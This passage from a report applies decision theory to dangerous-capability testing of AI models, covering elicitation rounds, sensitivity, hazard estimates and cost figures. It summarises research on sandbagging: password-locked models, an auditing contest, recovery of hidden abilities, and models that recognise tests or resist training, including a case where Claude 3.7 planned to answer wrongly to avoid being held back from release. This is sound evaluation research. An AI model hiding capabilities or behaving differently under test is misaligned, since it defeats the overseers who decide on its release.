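Raising L from 1,000 to 1,500 lengthens the test from three failures to five. But a larger L lowers the switching probability, and above 2,000 it changes the default to restriction. The value of the first round then falls, and by 3,000 an evaluator who considers one round at a time should not test at all.

A plan of several rounds can still be worthwhile at that point, but not at every value of L. If L were 1,000,000, the switching probability would be 0.0001, and the evaluator would need 18 failures in a row to get h below that, at a cost of about 90. By then the developer would have spent nearly as much as the safeguards cost, and releasing the model would be only about as good as restricting it. When the possible harm is that large and restriction prevents it, the developer should restrict the model rather than keep testing it.

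### False alarms

A success is not always conclusive. A grader may accept a synthesis route that would fail in a laboratory, or a model may solve a hacking task because it saw the solution in training. Let f be the chance that a round appears to reveal the capability in a model that lacks it. When release is the default and the developer acts on the alarm, the value of the round becomes:

EVSI = hs(L − K) − (1 − h)fK

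The new term is the expected cost of needless restrictions. If f is 0.02, this term lowers the value of the first round by 1.9, to 11.6. If f is 0.10, it lowers the value by 9.5, to 4, so the round is no longer worth its cost of 5. Most models in this example are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many needless restrictions. If the formula gives a negative number, the developer would do better to ignore the alarm, so the round is worth zero.

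Böttcher and Felder trace this formula to an 1884 paper in which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce valued tornado forecasts. Peirce considered only places where tornadoes were rare and people took no precautions by default. For the opposite case, where treatment or restriction is the default, Böttcher and Felder's version translates to:

EVSI = (1 − h)(1 − f)K − h(1 − s)(L − K)

The minimum is again zero. The first term is the saving from correctly clearing harmless models, and the second is the extra loss from wrongly clearing hazardous ones.

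A conservation problem described by Akinlotan and colleagues provides a check on the calculation. Managers of a threatened population of 100 frogs are considering moving half of them to a new site, which has a 50% chance of being diseased. If the site is clean, the population should grow to 135, and if it is diseased, the population should fall to 55. The expected population after a move is 95, fewer than the current 100, so the managers should leave the frogs where they are. A test detects the disease in 73% of diseased sites and correctly clears 94% of clean ones.

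Leaving the frogs alone is the cautious default, equivalent to restricting a model. It forgoes 35 frogs if the site is clean and saves 45 if it is diseased, so K is 35 and L − K is 45. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.94 × 35 − 0.5 × 0.27 × 45, or about 10.4 frogs, which matches the published answer. The test has a 39.5% chance of coming back positive and changing nothing.

### Graded scores

Many elicitation rounds produce a score, such as the share of a simulated attack that the model completed. The evaluator can treat each possible score as a separate result, work out what the developer would do after it, and add up the savings. Suppose a round has three possible results, with these probabilities:

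| Result | If capability present | If capability absent | h after the result | Best choice | Contribution to EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.018 | Release | 0 |
| Partial success | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.174 | Restrict | 8.5 |
| Full success | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.441 | Restrict | 11.6 |

A partial success contributes 0.05 × 0.40 × 900, for hazardous models that the developer restricts, minus 0.95 × 0.10 × 100, for harmless ones, which comes to 8.5. The whole round is worth 20.1. If the evaluator recorded only full successes, it would be worth 11.6, so ignoring partial success would lose more than 40% of the value.

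The cut-off depends on h as well as on the test. If h starts at 0.05, the developer should restrict after any result that is at least 2.1 times as likely from a hazardous model as from a harmless one, because such a result raises h to at least 0.1. If h starts at 0.02, the result would have to be about 5.4 times as likely, so a partial success, which is only four times as likely, would no longer be enough. A company that uses the same cut-off score for all its models will therefore set it too high for some and too low for others.

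With continuous scores, a test that is half as good as perfect information can be worth much less than half as much. Bickel gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well, whose value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value costs $2 million, which is about half the value of perfect information. But for a risk-neutral company, Bickel's formula values the survey at only about $0.8 million. In this setting, the survey would be worth half as much as perfect information only if the company were indifferent between drilling and not drilling. The company already leans towards drilling, so a weak signal will seldom change its decision.

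### The same problem in document searches

Researchers have recently applied this reasoning to searches through large collections of documents. Lawyers, patent specialists and medical researchers use software to rank documents by likely relevance, then read down the list. Most stopping rules aim for a target recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reader has found. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) argues that the reader should stop when further reading is unlikely to improve the decision enough to justify its cost.

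Fletcher and Stevenson first apply their analysis to patents. An adviser has to recommend filing or abandoning an application, which should fail if an earlier document describes the invention. One such document is decisive, just as one success is in the basic elicitation example. Let b be the probability that such a document exists, and p the probability that the next document on the list is one if any exist. After each miss, they lower b by the same calculation that lowers h after a failed round.

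Their second application is systematic reviews, in which researchers combine the published studies on a medical question. Here the reviewer has to decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test, which is worth adopting if it detects more than 75% of cases. After each study with usable data, the reviewer updates the estimated detection rate and recalculates the probability that the true rate is above 75%.

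In both cases the paper's basic rule is to continue reading while ρ × EVPI exceeds the cost of reading a document, where ρ is the chance that the next document provides useful evidence. Fletcher and Stevenson test three policies based on this rule. "Greedy" applies it to one document at a time. "Smooth" replaces ρ with its average over the next several documents, so that one unpromising document does not end the search. Under "Batch", the reader compares the summed value of several documents with their total cost and, if the value is greater, reads them all before checking again. Dividing both sides of the Batch condition by the number of documents gives the Smooth condition, so these two policies differ only in how often the reader can stop.

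The patent experiments used CLEF-IP 2009, a collection of almost two million documents, and tested the policies on 1,000 applications. Half were applications that examiners had rejected because of earlier documents. The other half were patents chosen so that nothing in the search pool counted against them. The systematic review experiments used 135 questions from 31 reviews of diagnostic tests, with 68 of the questions kept for the final evaluation.

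They compared their policies with four others. One reads a fixed number of documents, Kneedle stops when the rate of new finds levels off, QBCB stops when it can statistically certify a target recall, and GRLStop uses reinforcement learning to detect when it has reached a target recall. The main measure was net utility, which is the utility of the final decision minus a penalty for each document read. Utilities are scaled so that the absolute values for the four possible outcomes add up to 1, and the penalty per document is 0.001 for patents and 0.0001 for reviews. The columns show three switching probabilities.

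| Policy | Patents, q* = 0.8 | Patents, q* = 0.5 | Patents, q* = 0.2 | Reviews, q* = 0.8 | Reviews, q* = 0.5 | Reviews, q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| Smooth | 0.225 | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| Batch | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.129 | 0.196 |
| Fixed number | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.236 |
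| GRLStop | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.176 | −0.312 | −0.351 | −0.303 |
| Kneedle | −1.372 | −1.374 | −1.375 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| QBCB | −1.898 | −1.898 | −1.898 | 0.170 | 0.072 | 0.175 |

In the patent searches, a policy that made every decision correctly without reading anything would score 0.25, so the three new policies came fairly close to the maximum. At q* = 0.8, Greedy read an average of 3.4 documents and reached the right decision 89% of the time. QBCB was right every time, but it read 2,148 documents per application, and the cost of reading them far exceeded the benefit of the extra correct decisions. When Fletcher and Stevenson varied the cost of reading, the new policies' shortfall against the best available method stayed roughly constant, while that of the recall-based methods grew in proportion to the cost.

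The results for systematic reviews are more mixed. Batch did best at two of the three switching probabilities, but at q* = 0.2 reading a fixed 100 documents beat all three new policies. Batch made more correct decisions there than the fixed rule (94% against 87%), but it read over 550 documents per question.

These experiments support the general approach, but they were run under favourable conditions. The policies started from a probability of 0.5 that earlier documents existed, and Fletcher and Stevenson built the patent test set so that exactly half the applications had them. They could also estimate p from many past searches with known answers. They warn that the estimates may be worse where such data are scarce, and note that they tested only fixed rankings of documents. An evaluator working on a new AI model has neither a reliable starting probability nor a large set of past models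 whose hidden capabilities are known.

### An error in the printed bound

Fletcher and Stevenson justify their rule by stating that the value of reading one more document can't exceed ρ × EVPI. For patents they define ρ as b × p, the overall chance that the next document is decisive, but the bound is wrong under that definition.

Suppose that filing is the default. If the next document is decisive, the adviser switches to abandoning the application. Call the gain from that switch D, which plays the part of L − K in the elicitation example. The chance of finding such a document is b × p, so the value of reading it is:

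EVSI = b × p × D

Perfect information would produce the same gain whenever an earlier document exists, so the EVPI is b × D. The EVSI is therefore exactly p × EVPI. The printed bound, b × p × EVPI, counts b twice because the EVPI already includes it.

The error is clear when p = 1. The next document is then certain to be decisive if any decisive document exists, so reading it would reveal the truth and the EVSI must equal the EVPI. But the printed bound limits the EVSI to b × EVPI.

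The error is large when b is small. In the elicitation example at h = 0.05, the EVPI is 45 and the first round is worth 0.3 × 45, or 13.5. The printed bound would cap that value at 0.05 × 0.3 × 45, or about 0.7. An evaluator who relied on the bound would reject a first round that costs 5 and is worth 13.5, and would release the model without running any of the three worthwhile rounds.

All three policies also treat the bound as the value itself and continue whenever it exceeds the cost. Even a correct upper bound can only justify stopping, because a document that costs less than the bound may still be worth nothing. The policies tend to stop too early when filing is the default, because the bound is too low, and when abandoning is the default they can continue even though the next document has no value on its own. For example, with b = 0.5, q* = 0.2 and p = 0.3, a hit would confirm the decision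 to abandon and a miss would lower b only to about 0.41, so neither would change the decision. The printed rule still gives the document a value of 0.015, which is 15 times the cost of reading it.

The bound is sound for systematic reviews if ρ is the chance that a document contains usable data and this chance does not depend on how good the diagnostic test is. A document without usable data then has no value, and one with usable data is worth at most the EVPI. But a single study is usually worth much less than that, so a policy that treats the bound as a document's value will tend to read for too long. This may partly explain why the fixed budget of 100 documents did best at q* = 0.2. It beat Batch by 0.040, and Batch spent about 0.046 more on reading.

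The net-utility figures are still valid despite the error, because Fletcher and Stevenson calculated them from the actual decisions and reading costs. They show how well these particular policies performed, but a policy that used the correct value might do better or worse. For elicitation with conclusive successes, the correct bound is s × EVPI. This equals the value of the round when release is the default, and is at least as large as that value when restriction is the default. At h = 0.20, for example, s × EVPI is 24, although the round is worth nothing. An evaluator can use the bound to reject a round that costs more than 24, but needs the full formula to decide whether to run one that costs less.

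## Estimating the chance that a round reveals a hidden capability

The calculations so far have assumed values for the hazard probability h and the sensitivity s. Both are hard to estimate. Nobody has yet seen the model do the dangerous thing, so h is a judgement about something hidden. The sensitivity s is a success rate among models that have the capability, but the evaluator doesn't know whether this model is one of them.

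### Why h and s need separate estimates

The hazard probability describes the model, and the sensitivity describes the method. When release is the default, the value of the first round depends only on their product. It is therefore tempting to estimate the product directly, from the share of earlier models in which similar rounds found something. Suppose that share is 1.5%. Very different pairs of values would fit it:

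| h | s | Default | Value of the first round | h after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.0 | Release | 13.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Release | 13.5 | 0.036 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | Restrict | 0 | 0.137 |

In the top row, a failed round proves that the model lacks the capability, so testing ends. In the middle row, the evaluator should run another round. In the bottom row, the developer should restrict the model, and a single test this weak can't change that decision.

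The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. A new model that is more capable than its predecessors probably has a higher h. If it also needs more compute to perform at its best, or is better at recognising tests, the same round has a lower s.

To estimate s, an evaluator needs models known to have the capability. Sometimes a stronger test identifies them by eliciting the capability where a weaker test failed. Otherwise, researchers can hide a capability in a model and count how often elicitation recovers it.

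### What larger computing budgets reveal

AISI's research on computing budgets is the best recent evidence of what weaker tests miss. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and the results for the two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests of an overlapping set of models. The models could revise and resubmit their answers, and in half of the main runs they were told whether each submission was correct. Each model made five separate attempts at every task under each condition.

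| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (healthcare) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

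These averages hide wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks.

The cyber results are the most relevant to hazards. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's short hacking tasks, about 8% of which needed 10 million or more. The other cyber benchmark, a simulated 20-hour attack called The Last Ones, needed at least 30 million. AISI also estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the leading models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

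Some rounds are too short to find anything. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If the hazardous capability is an attack that would take a person 20 hours, a round that allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt has an s close to zero, however many times the testers repeat it, so its failure should leave h almost unchanged.

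A sensitivity estimated from a curve can be too high. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks at 1 million tokens and 50 at 10 million. If we pick one of those 50 tasks at random, there is an 80% chance that the model also solved it at 1 million. But 80% is an upper limit on the sensitivity s, because the model might solve some of the other 50 tasks with more tokens or better tools. Hazardous capabilities also tend to resemble the long, hard tasks that models fail on small budgets, so s is probably lower for them.

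The chance that a round reveals a hidden capability also depends on the number of attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. If those were its success rates on a single decisive task, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of including at least one success at the smaller budget and a 97% chance at the larger.

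Estimates of s also go out of date. Newer models gain more from large token budgets, and AISI finds that the growth in time horizons over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A sensitivity measured on last year's models is therefore probably too high for this year's at the same budget. Estimates also don't transfer easily from one set of tools to another. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation affected performance much more than differences in model version.

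A flat curve doesn't always mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, so another round that only lengthened each attempt would have had very little chance of revealing more. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On The Last Ones, the curves flattened for both the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their test procedure, which used one simple agent scaffold, and do not rule out larger gains with other methods.

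### Recovering a planted ability

Compute curves can't reveal an ability that the model didn't show at any budget. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting abilities, because they then know what is hidden. Later studies followed the example of *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which hid abilities behind a password. When the task called for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. For multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations.

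The failures in that study are more useful for setting s than the successes. Demonstrations written by a mediocre model often left performance far short of the full level. The researchers noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning worked poorly on mathematics because the locked model gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward. Small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

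Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the exercise into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which, named Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests. It gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 hours of staff time to find the underperformers without training the models, and 80 more in which it could train them. It classified one model of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The individual methods did as follows, including some results from after the contest:

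| Method | Cedar (underperforms on many tests) | Oak (underperforms on one hacking test) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Less improvement than in two harmless models | Some improvement, but no clear difference from harmless models |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Training on a demonstration of a different test | Strong recovery from most tests | Almost none |
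| Training the model not to refuse | None | None |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Small and unreliable improvement | Small and unreliable improvement |

The blue team still missed Oak because it had no time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, such as the hacking test. Training recovers everything when someone applies it, but here it added nothing to the round's sensitivity. An evaluator should estimate s for the round the team will actually manage to run, given its deadline and staff.

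Full recovery in two out of two models is also weak evidence of a high success rate. If the method worked on only 30% of such models, it would still succeed on both 9% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small for any statistical guarantee.

Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, by 10 percentage points on one set of science questions. This misled the blue team, whose job was to find models that were holding back. For a release decision, an ability that training draws out of a harmless model matters as much as one that a model was hiding, so most of these cases would not be false alarms. The tic-tac-toe results would be false alarms, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by copying the moves in its one demonstration.

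*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and compares methods on more models. In the main experiment, the researchers told four models to answer incorrectly, then tried to recover correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

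| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 27.3 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 30.8 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 27.8 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 20.0 |
| Random noise in the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 64.9 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 74.5 |
| The study's own method | 71.4 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 76.8 |

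Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between words. The study's own method looks for heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms, then trains a small adjustment to those heads alone.

Five worked examples raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9. The sensitivity of this method therefore depends on the model, and a figure from one family of models may be useless for another. Results also varied between runs of the same method. Fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights gave an average score of 77% on school science questions over five runs, with a reported spread of 32 points on either side. When results vary this much, repeating a failed round with only the random seed changed could well succeed.

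Niyigaba and colleagues also tried these methods on models built for an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One group was password-locked, and the other had undergone circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal states a model would use to produce the hidden answers. The figures are again percentages of correct answers, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
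|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 50 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 51 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 18 | 29 |
| The study's own method | 52 | 39 |

In this study, simple prompting beat fine-tuning on the password-locked model, the reverse of what Taylor and colleagues found. The two studies locked and trained their models differently, so neither result refutes the other. But an evaluator who had read only one study would have put nearly all their effort into a method that did badly in the other.

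### From planted abilities to real ones

Recovery rates from these studies are probably too high to use as s for a real model. A password lock is a simple switch, and the researchers had usually trained the model recently to perform the hidden task well, which may make the skill easier to recover. A naturally hidden ability could depend on context in more complicated ways. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging models might also adapt to resist elicitation.

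One reason to expect the opposite is that the red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that has to work out when and how to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor can find it. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not hide sandbagging reliably without special training, though they offer no strong assurance.

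These experiments are also limited to measuring whether a method can recover what a model already does under the right prompt. They do not measure what better tools or longer runs would add, so a recovery rate cannot be used to estimate the sensitivity of a round spent building a new agent scaffold.

An evaluator can explicitly discount the studies' results. Suppose a method recovers planted abilities 90% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a hidden ability in the real model would resemble a planted one. If the method would fail on an ability that did not resemble one, s is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3. The one-in-three figure is a guess, but stating it lets other people challenge it.

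### A formula for a suite of tests

An evaluator may have many tests of different difficulty instead of one decisive task. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a formula for this case. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale. The model's true level is yₜ, and ŷ is the highest level that the tests detect. The function r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, so it is high where testing is dense and accurate. The probability that the tests detect nothing above a level y is:

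F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The derivation starts from the probability density f(y) that y is the highest level detected. This equals the detection rate at y, r(y), times the probability F(y) that nothing above y has been detected, so f(y) = r(y)F(y). Since f is the derivative of F, dividing both sides by F(y) shows that r(y) is the derivative of ln F(y). Integrating up to yₜ, where F equals 1, gives the formula.

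A capability counts as hazardous at level y*. The tests miss it with probability F(y*), so the probability that they detect it is s = 1 − F(y*). For example, the scale might run from 0 to 10, with y* = 5 and a constant detection rate of 0.5 per unit.

- If the model's true level is 10, the tests miss the hazard with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or 0.08, so s is 0.92.
- If its true level is 5.7, they miss it with probability exp(−0.5 × 0.7), or 0.70, so s is only 0.3.
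- If its true level is 10 but the testers have built few tests above level 6, where the rate drops to 0.1, they miss it with probability exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 0.41, so s is 0.59.

So the same suite has a different sensitivity, s, for each model. It will usually detect a model that is far above the threshold and usually miss one that has just crossed it. Tests aimed above the threshold also contribute to s, although a developer might think they are unnecessary.

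The formula assumes that tests produce no false positives, that every danger falls on one scale, and that failing the harder tests reveals nothing about whether the AI model will pass the easier ones. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that r would be difficult to infer from such results. Evaluators would first need to run experiments to calibrate each test. For now, the formula is more useful for finding gaps in a test suite than for estimating s.

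### When rounds fail for the same reason

If the testers repeat the whole suite, we can model this as doubling r, which squares the probability of a miss. This assumes that rounds fail independently, as the evaluator in the running example did when multiplying by 0.7 after each failure. The assumption holds when each failure is due to chance, such as an unlucky random seed, but not when every round fails for the same reason.

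Suppose, in the running example, that if the model has the capability, there is a 0.5 chance that this sort of prompting will never reveal it. If prompting can reveal it, each round still has a 0.3 chance of doing so.

| | All of the hazard within reach | Half beyond reach |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first round | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| h after one failure | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Value of the second round | 9.6 | 4.8 |
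| Failures before stopping | 3 | 1 |
| h on stopping | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Lowest h that repeated failures can approach | 0 | 2.6% |

When prompting can't reach half the hazard, a second round would cost 5 but be worth only 4.8, so the evaluator stops after one failure, with h still near 4.3%. Most of the original risk remains, so stopping one method doesn't establish safety. Suppose a different method has a 0.3 chance of revealing the kind of capability that prompting can't reach. A round of it would be worth 6.8 at this point, so if it costs 5, the evaluator should switch to that method.

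The effect is larger for a suspicious model. At h = 0.20, three independent failures would lower the probability to 0.08 and allow the developer to release the model. But if half of the hazard is beyond the method's reach, h would never fall below about 0.11, which is above the switching probability of 0.1, so no amount of testing with that method could clear the model.

The average sensitivity of the first round doesn't show this problem. The discounted method described earlier, which works 90% of the time in one case out of three, also has an s of 0.3, and its first round is also worth 13.5. But a single failure nearly rules out the cases in which it works, so a second round would be worth about 1.4, compared with 9.6 if the rounds were independent. For every round after the first, the evaluator therefore needs to know why the previous one failed. Changing the method generally makes the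 failures less dependent than repeating it does, though two methods that both rely on prompting may miss a capability for the same reason.

### Models that recognise tests

Deliberate underperformance could make every round fail together. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it would insert security flaws on purpose. The evaluator starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned and runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved independently in 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce those odds to less than 1 in 20,000.

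That result depends almost entirely on the tests being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and would behave well in all of them. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is still about 9%, and another 1,000 would hardly change it.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can't tell tests from real use but chooses how often to misbehave. In the simplest version, it does best by misbehaving on about one task in a thousand, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests. The suite's sensitivity falls from almost 100% to 63% because the assistant has adjusted to the number of tests. In another version, the assistant sometimes sees clear proof that it is in real use. It can behave perfectly until that proof appears, so adding tests doesn't make it more likely to be caught.

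These examples concern misbehaviour, but a model that hides a capability causes the same difficulty. Its failures lose their value as evidence, though its successes still count because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

It remains uncertain how likely this is in current models. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, in a test where it was told that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers but submitted correct ones after concluding that the situation looked like a test of its ethics. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites evidence that some leading models have strategically underperformed without being told to, and describes detection methods as underdeveloped.

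One proposed warning sign of a hidden capability is a below-chance score on a multiple-choice test. The idea comes from clinical psychology, where a patient who scores below chance probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Llama's 16.5% in Niyigaba and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, because guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%. But in *Option-Order*, a smaller Llama model told to underperform mostly favoured particular answer positions, whatever the question. A model that does this can score close to chance, so a model may be hiding a capability even if its score isn't suspiciously low.

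Training may not solve the problem either. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models that researchers had trained to resist reinforcement learning kept their abilities hidden on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on other tasks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends planted-ability research to models that hold back on safety work, such as reviewing code for vulnerabilities. Overseers may not know the correct answers for such work, which makes it harder to train models on correct demonstrations.

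An evaluator can treat test-aware models as a separate share of the hazard with its own sensitivity. That sensitivity may be near zero for longer runs and new prompts, but it is probably higher for fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, the method that worked on both Cedar and Oak.

### Setting the hazard probability

Evaluators have less direct evidence for h than for s, and usually begin with expert judgement. This can go wrong, as it did in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The blue team expected all five models to be more capable than a weaker comparison model. One of the five was a copy of that weaker model, padded to look larger, and the team took its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging. The red team had set out to mislead the blue team, so the error rate is weak evidence about normal evaluations. Still, the mistake is a good reason to write down h, and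 the grounds for it, before reading the transcripts.

Experts don't need to agree on the exact value of h. In the running example, a single round is worth running whenever h is between 0.0185 and 0.130, so an expert who estimates 0.03 and one who estimates 0.08 would both run it.

Results from similar models provide a starting point, but they need correcting for what earlier tests missed. Suppose evaluators ran three independent rounds on each of 20 comparable models, each round with a sensitivity of 0.3, and found the capability in one model. Three such rounds would detect the capability in only about 66% of the models that have it, so the share that had it is more likely to be about 0.05/0.66, or 7.6%, than 5%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only one discovery.

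Past models can also be a poor guide when capabilities are growing quickly. Bova and colleagues warn that an evaluator who relies heavily on earlier estimates will carry their errors forward and be slow to notice when danger starts rising faster than before. If the new model is a large advance on the past models, h should be higher than an estimate based on them.

Running the model itself on smaller token budgets offers more specific evidence. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at 1 million tokens and 16% at 4 million, a gain of 3 points per doubling. If that trend continues, it will succeed on about 27% at 50 million tokens. If the evaluator has defined the hazardous capability as a success rate above 25%, and such forecasts typically miss by 10 points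 either way, h is about 0.58. The developer should then restrict the model unless a full-length run gives a good reason not to.

Such forecasts are still experimental. AISI is developing methods for them and lists their reliability as an open question. The straight line describes an average over many tasks, and it may flatten at token budgets that nobody has tried. It also can't predict success on a single all-or-nothing task, since a model that needs 30 million tokens to finish an attack will have a success rate of zero in every run with fewer tokens. Partial progress is more informative for such tasks, so AISI scores The Last Ones by how many of its 32 steps a model completes.

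If an evaluator sets h from the results of cheap runs, treating those runs as a failed round and lowering h again by Bayes's theorem would count the same evidence twice.

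## Putting figures on the loss, the safeguards and the cost of a round

While h and s are probabilities, L, K and c are amounts that the stopping rule adds, subtracts and compares, so they need a common unit and must cover the same period. To compare a loss of $500 million a year with a one-off safeguard cost, an evaluator must first decide how many years the release decision will last.

### What a single unit hides

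The usual unit is money, because most of K and c is already measured that way. Cyber harm is fairly easy to express in money. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use US dollars throughout, but note that attacks can also cause psychological harm, injury and death. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use dollars for cyberattacks but count biological harm in casualties, because any conversion to money would be open to dispute.

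The dollar value placed on a death can determine the decision. Suppose a hazardous release would cause 200 deaths on average. At $5 million per death, L is 1,000, and at h = 0.05 the evaluator should run the first round of the running example. At $15 million, L is 3,000, and the developer should restrict the model without running that round. A developer that counts casualties instead of dollars still places a value on them when it decides how much to spend on preventing them. If it pays $100 million to remove a 10% chance of those 200 deaths, it has implicitly valued each one at $5 million or more.

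A dollar total also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Most of the cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate comes from many small attacks, such as phishing, but one attack that shut down a country's hospitals could produce the same total. A developer who thinks the single large attack is worse has to give it extra weight in L.

L depends, as before, on whose losses it counts, and society's may be far larger than the developer's. L must also be finite, because an infinite loss would justify restriction at any h above zero, regardless of K and c.

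### Building L from a risk model

A quantitative risk model divides the harm into factors that people can estimate separately. Murray and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI and several other organisations, use four:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. The one they describe in most detail concerns gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. These gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. In the first set of estimates, AI gives attackers no real help.

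| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 ransomware groups, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | 150 from the staff time available, 350 from past successes, 400 from the income a gang needs |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 25% to 90% for the first step alone | Nine steps multiplied together |
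| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.05–0.4 million for ransom, $0.3–1.5 million for recovery | Average ransom of $165,000 plus recovery costs of $650,000 |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, because the attack fails if any step fails. The gang has a 60% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of running its malicious code, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on. An AI model that made the 50% step certain would double the expected harm, while one that made a 90% step certain would add only 11%.

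The next stage is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered what would happen if attackers had an AI that could complete a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A simulation drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total harm.

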